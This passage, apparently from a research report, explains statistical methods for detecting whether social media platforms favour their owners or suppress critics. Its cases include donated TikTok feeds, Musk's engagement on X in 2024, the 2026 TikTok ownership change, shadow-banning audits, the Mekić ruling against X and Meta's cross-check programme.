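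The dates were informative too. Political videos increased sharply after the CDU accepted AfD votes in parliament, and left-wing party videos increased the most. A researcher with only monthly totals might have suspected a change to the algorithm. The parliamentary vote is a simpler explanation for the surge, especially since the left-wing parties opposed it.

About 80% of the donors supported the Greens or the Left Party, which together won about 20% of the national vote. Most were women, most were aged 20 to 30, and very few lived in eastern Germany, where the AfD is strongest. The team acknowledged that it could not compare the influence of all the parties. The project continued in 2026 for elections in three German states. Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was sehen Berliner:innen vor der Wahl auf TikTok?* (2026) gives public view counts for Berlin, where Green videos had received more than 6 million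 views since July and AfD videos about 640,000. Donated feeds can show whether the Greens reached new voters or the same supporters many times, which view counts can't.

### Weighting the donors

The usual remedy for a lopsided sample is to count people from scarce groups more heavily:

weight = group's share of voters / group's share of donors

Suppose 500 people donate their feeds to researchers who want to know what share of the average voter's feed consists of the owner's posts.

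| Voters | Donors | Share of donors | Share of voters | Weight | Owner's share of feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 400 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 1% |
| Centre-right | 95 | 19% | 40% | 2.1 | 2% |
| Far right | 5 | 1% | 20% | 20 | 6% |

The weighted average is 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.4%, nearly twice the unweighted average of 1.24%. If the donors in each group resemble the group's other voters, 2.4% is the better estimate.

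But half of that figure comes from five people. If the owner's share in one of their feeds were 16% instead of 6%, the estimate would rise to 2.8%. The same change in one left-wing donor's feed would add only 0.01 points. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here it is 500² / 2,521, so the 500 donors provide about as much precision as 99 people sampled in the right proportions.

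More donors would fix that, but they wouldn't fix the other weakness, which is that far-right voters who respond to an appeal from a public broadcaster are probably unusual. If the owner's posts fill 12% of the feeds of the far-right voters who didn't respond, the true average is about 3.6%, and no weight can recover it because none of those people are in the data. Weighting by age, region and education as well would help only if people who match on all those traits also have similar feeds.

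### Facebook's objections in 2021

A platform can hardly object when users request their own data packages, since the law requires it to provide them. Browser extensions are easier for a platform to challenge, because terms of service often forbid automated collection. Facebook acted against two research projects on those grounds in 2021.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed an extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter in October 2020 and closed their accounts on 3 August 2021. Clark (2021) set out the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, writing that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and profile links, including data about people who had never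 installed it. He also wrote that the researchers had declined Facebook's offer of a more comprehensive set of advertising data.

Edelson and McCoy replied that they collected identifying information only about advertisers, and called privacy a pretext. Both sides' factual claims could be true if Clark meant advertisers, who are Facebook users too. But an advertiser who pays to show strangers a political message has a weaker claim to privacy than someone posting for friends.

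Clark also cited Facebook's privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Within two days, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau rebutted this part of the argument in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021). Levine wrote that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

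The Knight Institute, which represented the researchers, noted that Facebook closed the accounts hours after Edelson told the company they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks bad, but that study can't have started the dispute, because Facebook had made its threat more than nine months earlier.

AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, had a similar experience with Instagram, which Facebook owns. About 1,500 volunteers installed its extension, and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung used their data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds. AlgorithmWatch (2021) reported that Facebook complained in May 2021 about automated collection and warned of "more formal engagement". Facebook also argued that the project breached the GDPR by collecting pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that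 volunteers shared only their own feeds and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival. The nonprofit closed the project on 13 July because it could not afford a court case. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue.

Facebook's concern about bystanders was valid, because a feed contains other people's posts, some of them meant for a small circle. Even if a server deletes this data on arrival, it has already left the volunteer's computer, so it is better to remove it on the device, as donation tools do with packages. But Facebook's alternative, data supplied by the company, would not suit a study of owner bias, because the company under suspicion would choose the evidence. Such data can also be unreliable. AlgorithmWatch noted that almost half the British advertisements in Facebook's public library disappeared days before the 2019 general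 election.

### Before and after a change of owner

On 22 January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture with mostly American owners, and some users soon complained that their "For You" feeds contained much less politics. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) asked readers to donate their TikTok records because this complaint could not be tested with data on public posts.

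New test accounts could not have tested it either, because they had no feeds from before the sale. A package requested in February would normally cover both periods for the same person. Suppose the political share of viewing falls from 6% to 4% among American donors, and from 5% to 4.5% among Canadians, whose TikTok was not part of the deal. The change specific to the Americans is then

(4 − 6) − (4.5 − 5) = −1.5 percentage points

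Comparing donors with their own past removes fixed differences between people, and comparing Americans with Canadians helps to account for events that affected both countries. News that mattered only to Americans could still explain a difference between the two groups, as could a change in which videos the Americans skipped. People who had noticed less politics in their feeds would be the keenest to answer an appeal about censorship, so researchers could instead ask for donations to a general study of TikTok use. Donated records would then show better than test accounts whether the feeds of actual users changed when control of the company did.

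## Watching public engagement figures for sudden changes

Researchers can also look for a change in a platform's behaviour without any volunteers, because most large platforms display counts of views, likes and shares on public posts. They collect these counts for accounts the platform may be favouring or suppressing and for a comparison group, starting well before the suspected change. They then test for a structural break, a date at which the statistical behaviour of a series changes, and compare how the two groups changed. The counts cover everyone who saw a post, but they don't show who the viewers were or whether the recommender system brought them.

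### Finding a break and measuring it

A researcher who already suspects a date can use a Chow test. One version fits a model to the data from before that date, uses it to predict the later data, and checks whether the prediction errors are larger than chance would produce. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the test requires splitting the data in advance. If the date is unknown, the researcher can look for it with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. A simple form subtracts the overall average from each observation and keeps a running total of the differences.

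| Week | Views per post (millions) | Difference from the average (6.5) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| 4 | 5 | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| 5 | 8 | +1.5 | −6.5 |
| 6 | 9 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| 7 | 8 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| 8 | 9 | +2.5 | 0 |

The running total is furthest from zero in week 4, so the break probably came between weeks 4 and 5. But every series has a week like that, even if nothing happened, and searching for the best date makes a false alarm more likely. In a large sample, the F statistic for a single shift in the average has to exceed 3.84 if the researcher fixed the date beforehand, but about 8.7 if the researcher tested every date in the middle 70% of the series. A steady rise can also look like a sudden shift, because its running total has the same V shape, with the lowest point in the middle. *Structural Breaks in Time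 Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the more refined methods that economists use.

A break shows that something changed, but the same thing may have happened to everyone. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change from the other's, as in the example of American and Canadian TikTok donors. In logarithms, the formula is

effect = (ln S₂ − ln S₁) − (ln C₂ − ln C₁)

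The effect is ln(S₂/S₁) − ln(C₂/C₁), where S is the suspected account's average views per post, C is the comparison group's, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the change. The extra rise as a percentage is (e^effect − 1) × 100%. Suppose an owner's posts go from an average of 2 million views to 5 million, while those of the comparison accounts go from 200,000 to 300,000. The effect is 0.916 − 0.405 = 0.511, an extra rise of 67%.

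Logarithms matter because the owner's account is usually much bigger than the others. The owner gained 3 million views and the comparison accounts gained 100,000, so subtracting the raw numbers would leave 2.9 million views that seem specific to the owner. Logarithms compare proportional growth instead, which is fairer because a general rise in interest tends to lift big and small accounts by similar percentages.

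The method assumes that, without interference, both groups would have grown by the same percentage. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar percentages beforehand. They can also repeat the calculation for dates when nothing happened, and should distrust the method if effects keep appearing.

### Musk's figures in the summer of 2024

The best-known study of this kind is a working paper that Graham and Andrejevic (2024) published shortly before the American presidential election. They compared Musk's engagement on X with that of other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October 2024. The comparison accounts included Jack Posobiec, Tucker Carlson and Donald Trump Jr. on the right, and Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left. Using a CUSUM test, they found a break in Musk's figures around 13 July,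 the day he endorsed Trump.

| Measure | Musk's rise | Other accounts' rise | Musk's extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

The last column applies the logarithmic formula to their percentages. For views, the result is 2.38 / 1.57 − 1, or 52%. Relative to the other accounts, Musk's gain was largest in views. Graham and Andrejevic wrote that his boost was particularly large in reposts and likes, but those rose steeply for the other accounts too.

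The working paper estimates the effect in raw views. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Musk's posts averaged about 4.43 million more views than the others' before the break, and gained about 6.4 million more afterwards. If everyone, including Musk, had gained exactly 57%, this calculation would still have given Musk an extra 2.5 million views per post (57% of 4.43 million). The 6.4 million figure therefore overstates the increase that was specific to Musk.

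The same problem affects the second part of the study, which compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. The test detected a break on 14 July, after which the Republican accounts gained 952,300 more views per post than the Democratic ones. But the Republican accounts already had more views, so an equal percentage rise would also have given them a larger gain. Reposts showed no significant difference between the two groups.

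#### The same day as the shooting

A gunman tried to assassinate Trump on 13 July, and Musk endorsed him shortly afterwards. Pixel Envy's blog post *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* noted that the working paper never mentions the attempt. Graham and Andrejevic did mention it in their article for general readers, but not as an alternative explanation for the break. An event of that size would send people to social media whatever the algorithm did, and it would explain why every group's figures jumped at once.

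The comparison group removes some of this effect, because the shooting raised interest in other political accounts too, but it can't remove interest in Musk in particular. The endorsement was news about Musk, who then gave more than $100 million to a pro-Trump campaign group, interviewed Trump on X and handed out $1 million a day to registered voters. A lasting 52% rise relative to other political accounts is not obviously too large for someone who had just become one of the main figures in the campaign.

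An owner who decided to help a candidate might well start on the day of the endorsement, so both explanations predict the same date, and a more precise estimate of it would not decide between them. Outsiders also could not look for the change in X's published code because, according to Pixel Envy, the company had not updated the public version since July 2023.

The break date probably marks a real sudden change. If engagement had risen steadily from January to October, CUSUM would have put the break near the end of May. Engagement with the second group of accounts also broke within a day of the break in Musk's.

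#### Ten accounts, followers and replies

The comparison also includes few accounts. As with test accounts, the sample size is the number of accounts, so Musk counts as one case however often he posts. A researcher can run the same test on each comparison account and check whether Musk's result is still the most extreme. With ten comparison accounts, Musk would rank first by chance 1 time in 11, or 9%, and collecting more posts can't lower that figure. Reaching the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance takes at least 19 comparison accounts.

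The choice of accounts also affects the results. Harris became the Democratic candidate after Biden withdrew on 21 July, which must have raised her figures and made Musk's extra rise look smaller. Pixel Envy pointed out that in the party comparison, the Democratic-leaning accounts all belonged to politicians, while the Republican-leaning ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. A surge of interest in commentators would therefore have looked like increased engagement with Republicans.

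*Is there anything Left?* (Nutakki, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) followed 6,550 accounts of political leaders and parties in 12 countries from June 2021 to June 2023. After Musk bought Twitter, likes on these accounts' posts rose while reposts fell, with no significant difference between left and right. An analyst who had collected only one of these measures would have reported a rise or a fall in engagement, depending on the measure. An earlier study, *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022), found that engagement with contentious accounts rose more than engagement with ordinary users, but could not separate the effect of the takeover from any algorithmic boost. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they chose different accounts.

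Follower growth explains little of Musk's rise. His following grew from about 129 million in February 2023 to 203 million in October 2024, or roughly 2% a month, which is too slow to produce a jump in July. Changes in what he posted could distort the figures more. In three weeks of February 2023, replies made up about 80% of his activity, and replies usually get far fewer views than original posts. Suppose an original post gets 20 million views and a reply gets 1 million. If replies fall from 80% of the total to 70%, the average rises from 4.8 million to 6.7 million, a gain of about 40%, even though neither kind of post gets more views than before. Researchers should therefore analyse original posts and replies separately, and report total views as well as views per post.

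### Separating attention from boosting

In February 2023, Twitter engineers reportedly boosted Musk's posts, giving researchers a rare chance to see what such a change might look like from outside. For *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024), Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli collected everything that Musk and Biden posted from 1 to 21 February. They measured each post's views in standard deviations from the first week's average. Between 13 and 16 February, Musk's running average climbed to about four standard deviations above that baseline. Biden's showed no comparable rise.

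Musk's likes per view did not change. If the system had promoted his posts because people suddenly found them more interesting, a larger share of viewers should have liked them. The number of people quoting Musk for the first time also jumped and then returned to its earlier trend, at a rate per post that a model trained on the previous days predicted well. Gravino and colleagues conclude that greater visibility caused the extra engagement.

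They also say that this rules out unusually engaging posts as the cause, which is a little too strong, because a wave of curiosity might bring in people who like posts at the usual rate. The test can distinguish a change in the system from a change in what people want, but it can't show whether the change was deliberate. The reply bug that Musk described would leave the same traces as a deliberate boost, because it would also put ordinary posts in front of more people.

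Researchers can also compare engagement on one platform with activity on others. When attention comes from the news, people usually talk about the same person on every platform. The number of times people quoted Biden on Twitter rose and fell with mentions of him on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. Quotes of Musk did not follow mentions of him on those platforms, although they did follow Google searches. Searches for Musk also spiked for a few minutes on the night of 13 February, which Gravino and colleagues think came from users puzzled to find him all over their feeds. If a boost makes people search for the owner, a rise in searches does not prove that the interest came first. Researchers need data, preferably hourly, showing whether searches or quotes rose first.

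A rough version of the first check is possible for 2024. Musk's likes rose by a factor of 2.86 and his views by 2.38, so his likes per view rose by about 20%. For the comparison accounts, likes per view rose by about 46% (2.30 / 1.57). If X had ranked everyone by engagement alone, we might expect the others to have gained more views than Musk, but they gained fewer. This is only mild evidence for a boost, because likes are one signal among many, a rapidly growing audience usually includes less enthusiastic people, and dividing one average by another can mislead when a few posts go viral.

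The most useful data would show where the extra views came from. A boost in the ranked feed should mainly add "For You" views from people who don't follow Musk. News interest should also bring people to his profile through searches and links, and make followers pay more attention to his posts in the chronological feed. X has this breakdown, but its public counter combines all the views. Outsiders could instead compare Musk with other people who became prominent in the campaign at the same time, and check whether mentions of him elsewhere rose by a similar amount.

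### The change of ownership at TikTok

A joint venture took over TikTok's American business on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15% of it, and ByteDance kept nearly 20%, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*. Larry Ellison, who leads Oracle, is a close ally of Trump, so outsiders had an obvious reason to suspect owner bias.

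Within days, users said that TikTok was blocking or hiding videos critical of Trump and of raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), as well as videos about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis. Some could not send the word "Epstein", referring to the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, in private messages. Others saw less politics in their "For You" feed. The Deep Dive (2026) reported that users circulated before-and-after figures for the accounts of CNN and the Democratic Party as proof. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a state investigation, according to PBS News Hour.

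TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre on 25 January. The Washington Times (2026) quotes its statement that creators might temporarily see "0" views because of "a display error caused by server timeouts". If that was true, some of the best-known evidence of suppression came from a display error. The company under suspicion also produces the figures. Researchers should collect the counts again a few days later, when a display error should have disappeared.

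Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven colleagues tested the claims in Good Authority. They used more than 100,000 videos, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). They tracked how many public videos mentioned certain keywords from 1 to 29 January, and how many views those videos received. Some keywords concerned the alleged suppression ("ice", "alex pretti" and "renee good", the name of a woman killed by an ICE agent). Others were also political ("trump" and "epstein"), and two were unrelated to politics ("recipe" and "oscar").

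#### Recipes as a comparison group

Posts on all these subjects fell almost to zero on 25 January. A company that wanted to hide criticism of ICE would have no reason to stop people posting recipes, but a power cut would affect posts on both subjects. The magazine Reason (2026) noted that several videos from the National Football League had also shown zero views. The users who compared CNN's figures before and after the sale could have checked unrelated topics in minutes.

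The recovery can also help distinguish an outage from suppression. Mentions of ICE, Pretti and Good returned about 24 hours after the drop, and views began to rebound too. Suppression would normally continue until somebody ended it, although a company could also retreat after an outcry. How far views recover matters as much as whether they recover. If recipe videos had returned to 100% of their earlier views and videos about ICE to only 70%, the outage would not have explained the remaining gap. The data ended four days after the outage, so they can't show whether views recovered completely.

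The date of the sale also helped, because researchers had not picked it from the data. If the new owners had changed the rules as soon as they took control, videos about ICE should have started to fall behind recipes on 22 January. The drop came three days later, at the time of the reported outage. This timing is weaker evidence than the comparison with recipes, since new owners could easily need three days to change something.

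Guinaudeau and colleagues conclude that the outage explains the drop better than censorship does. They list several things that their data could not exclude:

- TikTok may have removed or hidden a small number of posts, too few to affect the overall trend.
- It may have suppressed one side, such as anti-Trump posts that mention ICE, if these were rare or if it promoted enough pro-Trump posts with the same keywords to make up for them.
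- It may have treated private posts differently. The team could not test the claim about "Epstein" in private messages at all.
- It may have censored topics outside the chosen keywords.
- The new owners may have changed the recommender system in ways that the totals would not show.

TikTok told NPR that it had not changed its algorithm. Guinaudeau told NPR that researchers could detect a massive change, such as all political content disappearing, but that subtle changes were nearly impossible to find without more data.

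#### The smallest effect a study could find

"Massive" and "subtle" would be more useful as numbers. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. If ordinary fluctuations give the estimated effect for ICE videos a standard error of 0.10 on a log scale, the smallest detectable effect is 0.28, or a fall in views of about 24%. If videos critical of ICE receive a quarter of all views on the subject and TikTok hid every one of them, total views would fall by 25%, which the study would just about detect. Halving their reach would lower the total by 12.5%, which the study would probably miss.

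In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) studied the platform under its new owners. They recorded the public counts of 2,753 videos every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026. The videos came from 67 accounts that took sides on ICE, Trump or Israel and Palestine. They report that views per follower differed between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ when they treated each hourly reading as independent, but that no topic showed a significant difference when they compared accounts instead.

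The extremely high statistical significance came from counting the same videos repeatedly. Ibrahim and Girmay showed this by randomly shuffling the political labels among the accounts, so that no real effect could exist. The hourly analysis still found a significant difference 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the analysis by account. The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and its videos were mostly in Arabic.

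Ibrahim and Girmay found no evidence of moderate or large suppression. Without suppression, a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have more views per follower than a randomly chosen anti-Trump one in 50% of pairings. Their data rule out a figure above about 75%, but a good deal of favouritism could still produce a figure between 50% and 75%.

The study's other estimates are less reassuring than its main result. After adjustment for follower count and video age, pro-Trump videos had about 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10% fewer views to six times as many, and a method better suited to so few accounts gives a p-value of 0.22. This is weak evidence of either favouritism or equal treatment. The original complaints were about ICE, but the study had only 21 videos on that subject, from 11 accounts, which is too few to support any conclusion.

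Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts also received more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay think this fits an enthusiastic audience better than suppression, but accept that it doesn't rule suppression out. It could even be evidence of suppression, because in a feed that rewards engagement, videos with more reactions should reach more people, and these didn't. But the reactions may have come mainly from loyal followers, or people may have watched the videos for less time, which public counts don't show.

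The study began more than two months after the sale, so it can't show whether anything changed. View counts also can't test a complaint about removal. In Talking Points Memo's *TikTok Doesn’t Want Us To Talk About the News* (2026), the journalist Hunter Walker reported that TikTok had quickly removed some of his videos, including one about Mussolini's great-grandson, and restored that one after he contacted its press office. A removed video has no public view count, and if it disappears before researchers first record it, it won't be in their data.

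## Testing for hidden removal, demotion and selective enforcement

Removal is harder to test than ranking because it leaves nothing to measure. An outsider who finds a gap in a critic's timeline can't tell whether the platform removed a post, the critic deleted one, or the critic never posted anything. A demoted post is still there, but outsiders don't know how many people would have seen it without the demotion.

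Groups also differ in how often they break the rules. Suppose a platform removes 90% of rule-breaking posts, whoever wrote them. If 4% of posts by the owner's critics break the rules and 2% of posts by supporters do, the platform will remove 3.6% of the critics' posts and 1.8% of the supporters'. The critics can truthfully say that their posts are removed at twice the rate, even though the enforcement is even-handed.

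### Matched posts

Researchers can test for selective enforcement by writing pairs of posts that break the rules equally and differ only in a detail that matters to the owner. The Markup applied the same idea when it tested X's slow links by sending one web address through two link shorteners. The posts should be borderline, because the platform will leave up everything harmless and remove everything flagrant, whoever the target is. The researchers publish the two versions in random order from separate new accounts with identical settings, then look for both from other accounts over several days. They use separate accounts because a platform may restrict a whole account over one post, and may treat near-identical posts from one account as spam.

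This invented example uses 200 pairs of posts. In each pair, one post mocks the platform's owner and the other mocks the head of another technology company in the same words. A post counts as "hidden" if the checking accounts could not find it.

| | Post about the other executive visible | Post about the other executive hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Post about the owner visible | 150 | 8 |
| Post about the owner hidden | 22 | 20 |

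The platform hid 42 posts about its owner (21%) and 28 about the other executive (14%). The 170 pairs in which both posts had the same fate say nothing about bias. In the other 30, the platform hid the post about its owner 22 times and the other post 8 times. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × [C(30,22) + C(30,23) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ = 0.016

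where C(30,22) is the number of ways to choose 22 pairs from 30. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. A test that ignored the pairing and simply compared 42 hidden posts with 28 would give a p-value of about 0.07 and miss the usual 5% threshold.

The result would show that the name matters, but not why. The owner's fans may have reported the posts, though this is less likely if the accounts have no followers and the researchers check within minutes. The name might also trigger a spam filter because scammers often use it. A second set of pairs that praise the two executives would help test this. A spam filter should hide praise of the owner too, while a system that protects the owner should hide only the mockery.

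### Looking for accounts from the outside

Researchers can also check existing accounts. In July 2018 Twitter denied shadow banning and attributed some restrictions that users had noticed to bugs. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested that explanation with three checks that anyone can make from another account:

- whether Twitter suggests the account when someone starts typing its name
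- whether the account appears in search results for its exact name
- whether its posts and replies are visible in conversations or replaced by a notice that they are unavailable

In April 2020 their software ran these checks on more than 2.5 million profiles. It started from random accounts, known bots, celebrities and members of the French parliament, and worked outwards through the accounts these had replied to or reposted. Twitter restricted 2.34% of the accounts in the networks around random users, 1.97% around bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around the politicians.

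If a bug restricted accounts at random, every network would have roughly the same share of restricted accounts. At the average rate of 2.34%, a network of 703 accounts would contain about 16. One network of that size contained about 319. A random bug would produce that many with a probability of around 10⁻³¹⁵. Accounts that had interacted with a restricted account had a 9.3% chance of being restricted themselves, four times the average.

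This rules out a bug that hits accounts at random, but few bugs do that. A spam filter, whether faulty or working perfectly, would hit accounts that behave alike, and such accounts often interact with each other. Le Merrer and colleagues also trained a model to predict which accounts Twitter had restricted, using only profile data such as the number of pictures posted and accounts followed. It was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That suggests Twitter's system was responding to users' behaviour, as a spam filter does. The study is therefore good evidence of hidden restrictions but not of a political motive, and Twitter had no controlling owner at the time. A test for owner bias would run the same checks on the owner's critics and on equally active accounts that never mention the owner.

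#### The restriction on Danny Mekić

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal scholar with about 20,000 followers on X, posted criticism of a European Union plan to scan private messages for child abuse images. Two days later, other users told him they could not find his account. According to the Court of Amsterdam (2024), X had dropped him from search results and suggestions, and from the feeds of people who did not follow him. X's automated system for detecting child abuse material had flagged the post. In January 2024, X's lawyers told him that the post had triggered the restriction and that it had not broken any rules.

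Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires a platform to give users a clear and specific reason when it restricts the visibility of their posts. X argued that it had sent Mekić three messages: an automatic reply that pointed him to the help centre, a general statement about child abuse filters, which he said he never received, and a letter from its lawyers. The letter did not explain the extent of the restriction or how to appeal. The court ruled on 5 July 2024 that X had broken both Article 17 and its contract with Mekić, a paying subscriber who had asked for $1.87 in compensation.

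Mekić also demanded his data. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that a court ordered X, on penalty of €4,000 a day, to disclose his "reputation scores", his labels and the notes in Guano, a system that records moderation actions on an account. X offered some of this information if he signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. By April 2026 he had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). That month the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of X's claims that they contained trade secrets, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports. X may still withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions.

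Nothing in the case suggests that Musk was involved, and he had no obvious interest in protecting the European Commission from criticism. The case shows how little a visibility check reveals about causes. The users who searched for Mekić were right that X had hidden him, but they could not have guessed why, and people are likely to suspect a political motive when a critic of the EU disappears from search.

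It also helped that X had hidden Mekić completely from search. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that anyone can show this by searching for the account, while demotion in a recommender system is much harder to prove. Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian politician, still won €27,279 from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over undisclosed restrictions. Meta said it had lifted them by the end of 2021. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Vandendriessche cited his page's reach figures as evidence that they had continued. Those figures are weaker evidence than a failed search, because a page can also lose reach when its audience loses interest.

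### Deleted posts and equal severity

To compare what a platform removes from different groups, researchers need copies of the posts from before the removal. If their software visits each account once every 24 hours, a post removed after six hours has only a 25% chance of being captured (6/24). Hourly visits would catch it. Slow collection also distorts the comparison if the platform removes one side's posts faster, because more of that side's removed posts will be missing. When a post disappears, the researchers should ask the author whether they deleted it themselves. Asking would also have helped with the complaints about TikTok in January 2026.

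Raters who don't know who wrote each post judge how seriously it breaks the rules. In an invented example, the owner's supporters wrote 400 posts that break the rules, and the owner's critics wrote another 400.

| Severity | Supporters' posts | Removed | Critics' posts | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 10% | 300 | 30% |
| Severe | 300 | 50% | 100 | 70% |
| All | 400 | 40% | 400 | 40% |

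The platform removes 40% of each side's posts and could present this as proof of fairness. But it is 20 percentage points more likely to remove a critic's post than an equally severe post by a supporter. The overall rates match only because the supporters' posts were more severe on average.

Le Merrer and colleagues mention a study of YouTube comments that found political bias in moderation under one null hypothesis but not under another. The table shows how that can happen. Equal removal at equal severity is the better standard for owner bias, because platforms' rules are about what a post contains, and a platform that follows them should treat similar posts alike. But raters who dislike the owner may rate critics' posts as less severe than they are, so it is safer to use raters with different politics and report how often they disagree.

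### Meta's exemptions for prominent users

A platform can also favour people by failing to enforce its rules against them. Meta's cross-check programme gives posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users an extra review before the company acts on them. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* notes that, according to disclosures by former employee Frances Haugen, the programme covered millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down.

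Meta had a reasonable argument for reviewing some decisions a second time. It told its Oversight Board, an independent body that it funds, that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. TipRanks' *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes cross-check program* quotes the Board's observation that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. But this justifies reviewing the decisions most likely to be wrong, and an error isn't more likely because the person posting is famous. The Board concluded in December 2022 that the programme put business concerns ahead of human rights.

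Meta's own staff had been harsher. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential 2019 review in which they found widespread favouritism and admitted, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly". Together, the two findings come close to meeting the definition of owner-directed bias, because the practice departed from stated policy and served the company's commercial interests. They don't show that Mark Zuckerberg used cross-check to protect himself or his political allies.

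Researchers could not have found this with matched posts, because they can't post as a celebrity. They could instead look for copies of the same forbidden image or video on prominent and ordinary accounts and record how long each stays up. Because the copies are identical, nobody has to rate their severity. Popular accounts probably attract more user reports, which should get their copies removed sooner. If the copies on popular accounts last longer anyway, an exemption is a likely explanation.

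Meta promised in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021, since updated) to make changes so that the system would be "more effective, accountable and equitable". In April 2024, it renamed part of the programme from Early Response Secondary Review to Secondary Sensitive Entity Review, so a separate review for selected accounts still existed then. Outsiders cannot tell from the promise or the new name whether Meta now treats users more equally.

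### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Article 24(5) of the DSA requires online platforms to send their moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that earlier transparency reports gave totals covering six months or more, while the database lists individual decisions and grows continuously. A researcher could use it to see whether a platform reported many more demotions of political posts after a change of owner, or treated one category of content differently than its competitors did.

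The companies supply the data themselves, and the quality is poor. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million entries that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' transparency reports. It found widespread inconsistencies, and X had the most. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but listed no fully automated actions in the database. The form also lets platforms comply with vague or minimal answers.

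Even accurate entries would be of limited use for detecting owner bias. The DSA forbids platforms to include personal data, so researchers can't check whether removed posts came from critics of the owner. When a platform exempts someone from a rule, it takes no action, so there is no entry. And a company that doesn't tell a user about a restriction, as X didn't tell Mekić, may well not report it to the Commission either.

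### China-related content on TikTok

Researchers have run a series of studies to test whether TikTok hides subjects that embarrass the Chinese government, each correcting some of the faults of the one before. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) counted the posts under 60 hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. It borrowed the method from TikTok, which had compared hashtags on the two platforms to defend itself against accusations of anti-Israel bias. Because Instagram had more users, the institute expected it to have 1.5 to 2 posts for each one on TikTok.

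| Subject | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | About 2 |
| American politics | A little over 2 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |

The institute saw "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests. The main criticism, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, was that the hashtag counts went back to each platform's launch, in 2010 for Instagram and 2017 for TikTok outside China. Interest in Tibet had spiked in April 2008 and December 2016, before TikTok launched outside China. TikTok's users are also younger, and people who were children during the Tibetan protests of 2008 may never have cared much about them.

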